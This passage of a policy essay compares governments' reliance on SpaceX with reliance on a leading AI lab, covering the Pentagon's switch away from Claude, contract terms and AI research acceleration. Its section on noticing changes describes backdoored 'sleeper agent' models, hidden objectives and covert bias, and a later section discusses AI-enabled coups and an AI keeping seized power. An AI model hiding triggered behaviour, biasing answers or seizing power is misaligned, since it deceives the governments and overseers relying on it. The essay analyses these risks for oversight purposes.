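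The fear of a sudden shutdown is a less convincing reason to single out Anthropic. The company could not switch off an installed model, and Michael did not identify anything it had done to stop the use its executive had asked about. A future Claude might refuse military work, but so might a future model from any other lab. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, which left it arguing that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. The appeals court relied instead on the company's refusal to accept a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. That refusal is a good reason to choose another supplier but weak evidence that Anthropic would disrupt an operation, since a company planning to do so would be more likely to sign the contract and keep quiet.

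### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's designation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted the deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The agreement allows any lawful use but refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced amendments by 2 March. Under the new wording, the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

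Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, doubts that OpenAI could enforce much of this. The limits refer to laws that the Pentagon interprets for itself. The word "intentionally" could exempt a search that collects information about Americans as a by-product of another task. If OpenAI objected, any remedy would probably come months or years after the event.

A lab's options in a dispute also depend on the type of contract it signed. The law sets out a dispute process for ordinary government contracts. If OpenAI signed an other transaction agreement, as press reports suggest, it has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. It could also end the agreement, but that would not undo what the Pentagon had already done. The *Washington Post* reported that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement, so a lab may not be able to leave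 in wartime.

OpenAI relies more on technology than on legal wording to enforce its limits. It says its models run only in the cloud, it controls access to them, and it can update the filters that check for violations. Cleared OpenAI staff are also involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI can change the filters while the military is using a model, whereas the company the Pentagon replaced could not interfere with a model once it was installed. Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a shutdown during an operation. The contract may remove that risk, but the filters could still block a request, and it is unclear whether the contract or the filters would prevail if the request were lawful. Altman told his staff that they would not make operational decisions and that he hoped the government would put up with the filters because the models were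 good.

Much less is public about Google and xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It gave virtually no contractual details, which Senator Warren's office criticized in its July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The deals came after Hegseth's January order, so they probably allow any lawful use. Altman predicted that xAI, at least, would tell the Pentagon it would do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but he was talking about a competitor.

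The list of eight also makes the market look more crowded than it is. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud services, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Now that Anthropic is no longer an option, a commander who needs one of the most capable models has perhaps three suppliers.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon narrowly missed both Trump's six-month deadline, which fell in late August 2026, and its own 180-day deadline, which fell at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If it kept to that schedule, the whole change took about seven months.

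The Pentagon moved its most sensitive work to other models first. Michael said that it had switched Maven months earlier. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements in early June, so the switch probably happened in late spring or summer. Until the switch, the military had little choice but to keep using Claude, and it reportedly did so in Iran just after the president had called Anthropic a danger to American troops.

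Several things made the change easier. The Pentagon had signed up the other three labs the previous summer, so it did not have to look for suppliers. Palantir could change the model in software that soldiers already knew. Dubach reports that the government takes an average of 243 days to process one person's security clearance, which is longer than the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for the whole change. The Pentagon could not have kept close to that schedule if the new suppliers had needed to hire and clear all their staff first.

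Michael said the change had "been great". He said soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to say this. The Pentagon has not published test results, the cost of the change, or any account of work that suffered during it. One official told Vincent that Claude at home let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He mostly blamed the systems, which did not let him build AI agents or connect a model to his email, so his complaint is weak evidence of which model is better.

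Civilian agencies moved much faster because Claude was convenient but not essential for most of them. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Dubach argued in March that once a lab is embedded in classified systems, the cost of replacing it becomes close to prohibitive. This turned out to be wrong about Claude, which the Pentagon replaced as the model inside Maven. It may be right about Palantir, because the Pentagon kept Maven, Palantir's system, which was already connected to the data and familiar to its users.

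The government did not give up Anthropic completely, either. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity. According to press reports in the court record, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA began deploying it that month, while White House officials discussed working with Anthropic. The government could find substitutes for what Claude already did, but it wanted a new model that might do something other models could not.

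### SpaceX adds an AI lab

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, the same month Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The Pentagon now gets launches, satellite communications and one of its replacements for Claude from a single company with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic's exclusion helped SpaceX by removing a competitor just as the Pentagon needed other models for classified work.

The Pentagon could replace Grok far more easily than Falcon 9 or Starshield. It already has OpenAI and Google models and has been through one migration. But because SpaceX sells all three, a dispute over one could spread to the others. The company could offer cheaper Starshield subscriptions to a customer that also took Grok, or be slow to agree on launches while officials threatened to drop its models. Nothing public suggests it has done either. Officials would still have to consider the possibility, as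 they did when Musk's post about drones preceded a price increase.

The merger also makes it harder for the government to treat SpaceX as it treated Anthropic. If SpaceX refused to let the Pentagon use Grok for some lawful purpose, officials could stop buying Grok, but Hegseth could not sensibly order every military contractor to stop doing business with SpaceX. Northrop Grumman, for example, supplies the sensors for SpaceX's spy satellites and launches its Cygnus cargo ship on Falcon 9. When officials looked for SpaceX contracts to cut after Trump and Musk quarreled in June 2025, they found that they needed most of them. Anthropic had no rockets, so the government could punish it and put up with a difficult seven months.

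## Which lessons carry over from SpaceX to a leading AI lab

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Vulcan, one of the few possible substitutes for Falcon 9, first flew almost nine years after it was announced. At least for now, a government therefore has less reason to fear being unable to replace an AI lab than being unable to replace SpaceX, but more reason to worry that the lab could change its service without anybody noticing.

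| Feature | SpaceX | A leading AI lab | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to replace | Years | Months | No, unless one lab pulls far ahead |
| Who can switch the service off | SpaceX, which runs the network | Depends on whose computers run the model | Only in some arrangements |
| How soon users notice a change | Within a day | At once for a refusal, perhaps never for a slight bias | No, and the AI case is worse |
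| Who gets the fullest service | SpaceX decides, mostly through its plans | The lab decides, partly by vetting applicants | Yes |
| What the supplier needs from the state | Licences, frequencies and launch pads | Freedom to serve foreign customers | Partly |

### Why a model is easier to replace than a rocket

A new rocket needs engines, a factory, a launch pad and a run of successful flights before anyone trusts it with an expensive satellite. A trained model is a file that can be copied to as many data centres as have the chips to run it, so a lab with a good model but little government work can take on a lot more fairly quickly. OpenAI, Google and xAI all had working models to sell when Hegseth banned Claude.

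The government also has a fallback in AI that doesn't exist in launch. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these open-weight models with the best closed models, which companies sell without publishing the weights. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

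Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at a little over four months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

The American military is very unlikely to use a Chinese model for its operations, so its fallback is about six months old. For much office and intelligence work, that would be only a nuisance. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Six months matters more to a team trying to find vulnerabilities in a military network before an attacker does.

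Test scores also don't measure most of the work of switching. The Pentagon already had agreements with the other labs when it replaced Claude. A ministry that had dealt with only one lab and built its systems around that lab's model would probably take longer to switch.

### Could one lab pull away?

SpaceX's lead helped it get further ahead, because Starlink's many launches made Falcon 9 cheaper and more reliable. An AI lab's lead may grow faster in this way, because the lab can use its best model to help build the next one. The lab with the best model would then get the most help. Rivals could not catch up by buying the same model if the lab kept it for its own researchers.

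The most detailed public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. They tentatively guessed that help from AI explained about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

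Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. She is employed at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she gives her own views. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (Those figures fit a past in which methods supplied between half and two-thirds of all progress.)

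Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress in methods follows the square root of their product:

$$\text{pace of better methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same compute for experiments, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a multiplier of about twelve, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Her result also depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour counted for 70 percent instead of half, the same calculation would give a multiplier of roughly three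 to five before allowing for harder ideas.

Whether this widens a lead depends on whether the other labs speed up too. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the rival also doubles its pace, it will soon be only a month and a half behind, because it covers the same distance in half the time. If the rival doesn't speed up, then after a year the leader will have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival 12, so the gap will have grown from three months to 15.

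In that second case, Raschka's method would understate the problem. It measures the time since the leader passed the rival's present level, which would be seven and a half months. But a government that needed a substitute as good as the leader's present model would have to wait 15 months for the rival to build one.

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, so the assessment cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier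 scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

Judging by the models that are sold or available to download, no lab yet appears to be pulling away from its competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leaders when its weights came out in November 2026, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, both earlier flagship releases. But if the leaders have sped up, 64 days covers more progress than it used to. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer once its unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI improves itself.) He also thinks that METR's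 findings fit OpenAI's statements about its own progress, which would mean that several labs are speeding up and no single lab is pulling away.

A widening lead is therefore plausible but unproven. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The Pentagon replaced a lab within months in 2026, but governments would be unwise to assume from this that they could still do so in 2030.

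Governments might also be late to find out how far ahead a lab is. Anyone can count rocket launches, but outsiders cannot see a lab's unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason, and Anthropic did let METR see the evidence, but secrecy that protects a lab's lead also hides the size of that lead from outsiders.

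In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government that read only the public version would have had a slightly more reassuring picture than Anthropic had.

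### Whose computers run the model

SpaceX can limit a Starshield terminal because every terminal has to keep getting permission from SpaceX's network. A model needs no such permission once somebody else has the weights. What a lab can do to a government customer depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the lab can change by itself | What the government still needs from the lab |
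|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service | Who has access, which requests the filters block, which version answers | Everything |
| A cloud company's or contractor's computers | Anything from nearly everything to nothing, depending on the contracts | New versions and some technical help |
| The government's own computers | Nothing, if the lab has no remote access | New versions |
| The government's own computers, with an open-weight model | Nothing | Nothing, unless it wants the developer's next release |

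A leading AI lab most resembles Starlink when it runs the model itself, because its customers, much like a drone crew with a Starlink terminal, lose access if the provider cuts off service. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and announced the same day that it had to disable both for all its customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

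When a cloud company or contractor sits between the lab and the government, it is harder to trace who controls the model. Anthropic could not alter Claude Gov after handing it over, while OpenAI says it can update the filters on the models it runs for the Pentagon in the cloud. Tillipman notes that when a model reaches soldiers inside another company's product, the rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts. The lab's own agreement with the government may not settle how anyone uses the model. Ukraine had trouble even with only two parties involved. If an AI service changed, officials might have to ask the lab, the host and the contractor which of them had changed it.

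A model on the government's own computers is more like the spy satellites that SpaceX built for the National Reconnaissance Office, except that it falls behind newer models instead of wearing out. If METR is right about how fast AI is improving, a model that goes six months without an update misses what used to be a year's progress. Hosting the model protects the government from a sudden shutdown, but the faster AI improves, the sooner the government has to go back to the lab for a newer one.

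Each return is also a chance for the lab to change what the model does, and the government would install the change itself.

### Noticing that something has changed

A Ukrainian adviser published the Starshield speed limit the day after it appeared. Users can easily measure speed and tell whether a link is working.

A refusal by an AI model is easy to notice because the response states it. It is much harder to notice when a model helps but does the job slightly worse than it could, because the user seldom knows what the best answer would have been.

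Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one kind of task and its successor only 75 percent. A tester would need about 1,100 tasks per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and someone would have to grade them all. If the success rate fell to 40 percent instead, two dozen tasks per version would be enough. A drop could also affect a single subject. If that subject made up one task in a hundred, a tester who didn't know which subject was affected would need about 110,000 tasks per version to include enough from that subject.

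A bias can be even harder to find than poor work. An official might ask Grok to compare bids for a launch contract when Grok's owner, SpaceX, is one of the bidders. If the answers slightly favored SpaceX, each one could still look like a reasonable judgment, and only a large number of comparisons would show the pattern. Nothing public suggests that Grok's answers are biased in this way, or that any leading lab has secretly weakened or biased a model it sold to a government. Such a bias could also arise by accident from a model's training data.

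Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, showed that a developer can deliberately hide harmful behaviour in a model. They trained models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared in a request and then misbehave. Ordinary safety training mostly failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model without the cue would have found nothing wrong.

How much an inspector can find depends on how much access the lab gives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. The experiment was small, with one model and four teams, but its result is what one would expect. Most governments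 have only the kind of access the fourth team had.

One advantage for governments that host a model themselves is that the file stays the same, so they can keep testing it for months and rely on what they learn. On the lab's own service, the model may change within a month of passing a test.

Buyers can inspect an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but the weights don't show what the developer did in training. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to be wary of Kimi, an open-weight model, however well it scores on tests.

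### One model, two kinds of customer

SpaceX decides which customers may use its network at sea or in the air based mostly on the plan they pay for, whereas AI labs have begun to sort customers by who they are.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published that November, describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is on general sale. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only authorised organisations can use it, as Gangwar reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Organisations that do security work or biomedical research can apply for access. Both versions cost $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent and $40 per million received, so access to Mythos depends on authorisation rather than price.

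The reason for the split is sound. The skill that lets a hospital's security team find a hole in its network also lets a criminal find it. Anthropic would arm attackers if it sold Mythos to everyone, but defenders would lose a good tool if it sold to no one. Somebody therefore has to choose among the applicants, and here Anthropic, a private company, makes that choice.

That gives Anthropic a power over governments that resembles SpaceX's power to set the limits of Starlink's coverage. A ministry that could not get Mythos would still have Fable and could turn to another lab. If no other lab would sell it an equivalent, it might have to wait six or seven months, by Barry's estimate, for an open-weight model with similar cybersecurity skill. Attackers could download that model on the same day, so the ministry would have lost the months it could have used to repair its systems first. Anthropic's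 arrangement is at least more open than the one in Crimea, where Ukraine did not know where Starlink's coverage ended, because applicants for Mythos know that a restricted version exists and how to ask for it.

Washington can overrule a lab's choice of customers. The June order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. An allied government that relied on either model would have lost it through a decision it had no part in, just as Ukraine lost Starshield's speed.

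The allies still lost the service, but they knew which government had made the decision, because it sent Anthropic a letter and Anthropic told the public within hours. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. In October, SpaceX either had no such letter or chose not to show it.

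### Unaccountable power or a check on the state

Starlink's history is good reason to distrust private companies' discretion, and an AI lab could have broader influence than SpaceX had in Ukraine. A model helps write an officer's messages and may also select which reports the officer reads, while a satellite network carries the messages unchanged.

Tillipman objects to how the Pentagon and the labs have settled the limits on military AI between themselves. She thinks Congress and the courts should decide questions about surveillance and targeting, rather than a lab or the Pentagon deciding them in a purchasing agreement.

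That answer is right in principle, but it assumes a government that obeys Congress and the courts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what might happen if the government did not. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and coups have failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would need far fewer accomplices. The paper warns of AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden in a model, and a few people having exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

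On this view, a lab's ability to refuse replaces part of the check that soldiers provided when they could refuse orders. Limiting the government to "any lawful use" offers less protection than it seems to, because the government itself decides at the time what is lawful. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration has also drafted a contract clause for civilian agencies that would forbid an AI system to refuse work because of its maker's own policies. The clause would stop a lab from imposing its politics on a tax office, but depending on its wording, it might also prevent refusals that protect people from an official who is breaking the law.

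The coup argument gives lab executives only limited support, because Davidson and colleagues count the heads of AI companies among the people who could seize power. A chief executive who can decide case by case what a model will do for a government has the kind of personal control that the paper warns about. Some readers of the paper have added that anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with the job, and an AI system with aims of its own might keep the power.

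A standing rule is different from a decision about a particular operation. A lab could publish a rule that its models will not help anyone, including its own staff, take power illegally. Officials would know about the rule before they signed a contract, and it would apply to a president and a chief executive alike. Musk's refusal over Crimea was closer to a decision about one operation, since Ukraine learned of the limit only when it asked for help. Anthropic's two exclusions were standing rules. The Pentagon's alarm was most understandable over Anthropic's reported suggestion that officials could phone for an exception, which was not a standing rule.

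Standing rules have a weakness too, because in a real coup both sides usually claim to be the lawful government. Officers defending an elected president might ask a model for the same help as officers trying to overthrow one, and the model would have only their word to tell them apart. A rule that made the model refuse both could help whichever side had more soldiers.

Competition also weakens a lab's refusal, since the Pentagon had three other labs to ask when Anthropic said no. One supplier's refusal can stop a determined government only if that supplier is hard to replace, but this also makes the supplier's discretion dangerous when its judgment is bad.

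Anthropic's refusal still had an effect because it was public. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting the company's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store, according to Tillipman. Within days, OpenAI tightened its wording on domestic surveillance. The new wording may achieve little, but the refusal started a public debate about an issue that would otherwise have stayed inside a negotiation. A lab in a competitive market can alert the public even though it cannot stop the government.

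SpaceX did not do even that in October 2026. If the White House ordered the speed cap, SpaceX complied and told the public nothing until Ukrainian drones had lost their links. If Musk ordered it, private discretion caused the trouble. Either way, the episode gives little reason to hope that a powerful contractor will restrain the state.

Overall, the record supports narrow limits that a lab sets and announces in advance, in a market where the government can buy from other suppliers. Such limits delayed the Pentagon by some months in 2026 and gave the public a warning. The case for giving a company wider discretion rests on emergencies that have not happened, and it holds only if the company's leaders would be more trustworthy than the government's in such an emergency.

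### One project with one contractor

A government could end the competition between domestic labs by pooling the country's AI chips and researchers in a single project and hiring one lab to run it. There are serious reasons to want this, since guards would have only one set of model weights to protect from spies, labs would stop rushing to beat each other, and Congress would have only one programme to oversee.

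The project would also recreate the position SpaceX holds in launch. The government would have no domestic second source, and open-weight models might fall further behind if the project's AI sped up its research. Government ownership of the weights would prevent the contractor from switching off the current model, but it would not provide the people who know how to train the next one, just as owning spy satellites does not give the National Reconnaissance Office the expertise to build more.

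For those who fear unaccountable companies, much would therefore depend on the contract's terms. A contractor would have more discretion than any AI lab has today if it ran the computers, employed all the experts and could keep its methods secret. It would have less if it worked in government buildings, under officials who could read its training records. Those officials would also have the kind of access that let three teams find a hidden aim that a fourth team, without such access, could not find. The inspectors would have to be independent of the people running the project, though, or they would be checking their own superiors' work.

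The effect on the coup argument is less obvious. With no competitor to take the work, the contractor's refusal could stop a government, but refusing would also be much harder. SpaceX can hold out in a dispute because most of its revenue comes from customers other than the government. A lab whose only customer was the state could not hold out for long, and the state could use the Defense Production Act or put someone else in charge of the same staff and computers.

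The pressures that worked in March 2026 would also mostly disappear. Users could not boycott a product that was not sold to them. Researchers who objected could resign, but they would have no rival lab to join and might not be free to explain why they left. The capabilities would belong to very few people, which is one of the conditions Davidson and colleagues fear.

Both arguments also depend on the company and the government sometimes disagreeing, since the company is a danger when it defies elected officials and a check when it resists officials who abuse their power. If a president and the head of the only AI project wanted the same thing, neither would restrain the other, and an outsider might not know which of them had given an order. In October 2026 Congress at least had reports from soldiers at the front that their drones had slowed down.

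## Safeguards against a contractor that cannot be replaced

A government can protect itself by making a contractor easier to replace, usually by paying for a second supplier. It can also limit what the contractor can do in the meantime, through contract terms, government ownership or laws that compel production. The Pentagon has tried most of these safeguards with SpaceX, and they have worked less well than it hoped. Some should work better with an AI lab.

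### The price of a second rocket

The Pentagon's April 2025 launch awards give a rough idea of what it pays to have more than one launch company. Dividing the value of each U.S. Space Force contract by its expected number of missions gives an average price per mission.

| Company | Expected value | Missions | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $5.92 billion | 28 | $212 million |
| ULA | $5.37 billion | 19 | $282 million |
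| Blue Origin | $2.39 billion | 7 | $341 million |
| All three | $13.68 billion | 54 | $253 million |

If SpaceX flew all 54 missions at its own average price, they would cost $11.42 billion. Using the other two companies therefore adds about $2.25 billion, or 20 percent. Over five years of orders, that is $450 million a year, about 3 percent of Space Systems Command's annual budget of $15.6 billion for space systems.

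The missions differ in weight and orbit, so some of the price gap may reflect harder missions. Orders from the first two years offer a partial check. SpaceX received 12 missions at an average of $130 million, and ULA received four at an average of $214 million. If that $84 million gap held for all 26 missions outside SpaceX, the premium would be about $2.2 billion, almost the same as the estimate from contract averages. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the ordered missions cost much less than the contract averages and none went to Blue Origin.

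The estimate also assumes that SpaceX would charge the same without competitors. If it raised its prices by 20 percent once it was the only supplier, the Pentagon would save nothing by dropping the others. This is plausible, since SpaceX asked for five times the old fee to connect attack drones when the Pentagon had no alternative.

### What the Pentagon got for the money

ULA's Vulcan rocket was supposed to fly seven national security missions in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. It flew only one, in February, before the Space Force stopped using it. On 15 November another Vulcan failed ten minutes into a flight and lost 40 satellites for Amazon's Leo network. Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* notes that ULA had never lost a mission before. With Blue Origin's New Glenn also grounded until at least January, SpaceX was the only one of the Pentagon's three contracted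 launch companies that could fly.

Launches under the 2025 awards run from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, so the missions Vulcan missed in 2026 must mostly have come from an earlier round. Those misses therefore don't mean that the Pentagon has already wasted $2.25 billion. It is paying for the later years, when it will need ULA and Blue Origin because SpaceX will have stopped selling Falcon 9 flights.

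*ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Quilty Space that the industry will be about 150 medium and heavy launches short through 2030. The worst year would be 2028, when 44 missions would lack launch capacity. Quilty made the forecast before the November failure. It also found that established rocket makers typically missed the date for a new rocket's first flight by two to four years, and that new launch companies average fewer than three flights a year in their first five years. If the Pentagon had dropped ULA in 2025 to save money, it could not have found a replacement by 2028.

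The premium still looks worth paying, but with it the Pentagon bought the right to order launches, not rockets that were ready to fly. It could spend some of the money on readiness, for example by funding a second Florida launch pad for Blue Origin.

### A second AI lab

Keeping a second supplier is much cheaper in AI than in space launch. The premium for doing so is the share of work that goes to the more expensive suppliers, multiplied by how much more they charge. SpaceX's rivals got 48 percent of the missions at prices averaging 41 percent higher, a premium of about 20 percent. An agency that sent a tenth of its AI work to a second lab at twice the price would pay 10 percent more, and the second lab might well charge the same as the first.

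An agency should give its backup lab real work, because nobody knows whether an unused backup will do the job. NASA had Boeing's Starliner under contract for a decade before its first crewed flight showed that it wasn't ready. An agency could also occasionally switch off its main model for a day to see what stops working.

The backup also needs to keep working through whatever disables the main supplier. Cygnus can't replace Dragon while Falcon 9 is grounded, because both fly on it, and two AI models in the same company's data centres could also fail together. A second American lab would not protect an allied government if Washington ordered every American lab to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do with two models in June.

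### Ukraine and Europe look for another network

Ukraine and its allies want a satellite network that neither Musk nor Washington can slow down. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) describes most of the candidates. Amazon Leo would protect them from Musk but not from Washington, because it is American.

| Network | Satellites | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Eutelsat's OneWeb (French and British) | More than 600 in orbit | In service; SpaceX is due to launch 32 new ones |
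| Amazon Leo (American) | About 300 in orbit in May 2026 | Still growing; lost 40 in November |
| IRIS² (European Union) | 348 planned | First launches expected in 2029 |
| OBRIA (Ukrainian, with a Danish partner) | One, for testing | Launched on 1 October 2026 |
| Iceye and Nokia (Finnish) | None yet | First satellites of their wider programme expected in 2028 |

Canada is also backing Telesat's planned Lightspeed network with a contract worth CA$2.3 billion. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) suggests that Ukraine could eventually use the network.

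OneWeb is the only sizable European network operating today, and its terminals are poorly suited to drones. They cost up to $10,000, and even the portable military version that Eutelsat introduced in February weighs about nine kilograms, too heavy for a small interceptor drone. A Ukrainian FP-2 strike drone, which can carry 200 kg, could lift one, but the terminal would also have to work in flight.

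Ukraine would be safer even if it replaced only part of Starlink. A command post stays in one place for a while and can manage with a heavy terminal, so OneWeb could already serve as its backup. Drone crews will probably depend on SpaceX until late in the decade.

Several of these alternatives also rely on SpaceX for launch. OBRIA's test satellite, for example, went up on a Falcon 9. This dependence is limited, because SpaceX can't switch off another company's satellite once it is in orbit. But SpaceX can decline to launch the next one, and it has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings for flights after 2028, a cutoff that falls just before IRIS² is due to begin. Europe's own Ariane 6 and Vega C rockets fly far less often than Falcon 9.

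An ally that fears losing access to an American AI model has an easier option, which is to download an open-weight model now, test it, and keep it on its own computers. That model would be months behind the best models, but the ally would not have to wait until 2029 for it.

### What a better contract could say

A better contract could have prevented much of the confusion over the Starshield speed cap. It could have required SpaceX to give 30 days' notice before restricting the service, and named the one official whose written order could shorten that period. It could also have given the Pentagon its own copy of the log of every change to the network's settings, so that officials could have found out within an hour who had set the cap.

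The contract could also have required the company to keep providing the service during a dispute. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, the contractor typically has to keep working and seek compensation later. Other transaction agreements include this duty only if the agency negotiates it.

A continuity clause should last as long as the government needs to find a replacement. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and a lab could reasonably promise to continue service for that long. Replacing a rocket would take several years, and few companies would agree to keep a production line open that long after they wanted to close it. Companies in the Space Force's wartime reserve would promise to continue service in a crisis, but the first six chosen all monitor objects in space (Albon 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*).

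### Why good terms can still fail

Penalties don't deter a supplier much if the contract is small and the buyer can't leave. Forfeiting the entire $23 million of the Pentagon's first contract for Starlink in Ukraine would have cost SpaceX less than half a day's revenue at its 2025 rate. The Pentagon could demand a far larger penalty, but SpaceX would have to agree to it, and no competitor is offering better terms. Officials might also hesitate to collect a penalty from the company due to launch their next satellite.

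Trump's behaviour in October fits this pattern. YAC News reports that he telephoned Musk and asked him, apparently as a favour, to lift the restrictions on a service the Pentagon had bought.

A buyer also can't enforce a term if it can't tell that the supplier has broken it. Ukrainian crews noticed the speed cap almost at once, but two months later the public still doesn't know who ordered it. A log of service changes and who ordered them would help, as long as SpaceX could not alter the customer's copy. The log would not have helped Ukraine directly, because the Pentagon was the customer. An ally in that position needs its own right to be notified of changes and to see the log.

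With AI, the government may not be able to detect the breach. If it hosts the model, it can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it every day. This detects changes to the model but doesn't measure whether the original was any good. If the lab hosts the model, the government has to trust the lab's report of which version is running, or pay an independent auditor to check.

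A strict 30-day notice rule would be too slow for some security fixes, because labs sometimes have to block a newly discovered way around their safeguards within hours. The contract could let them make urgent fixes immediately and report them the same day. A government order like the one in June, which Anthropic obeyed the day it arrived, would also override a notice clause.

### The draft federal clause on AI

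Federal agencies are starting to write rules of this kind. The Pentagon is acting on Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. For civilian agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause in March 2026 and has since revised it heavily.

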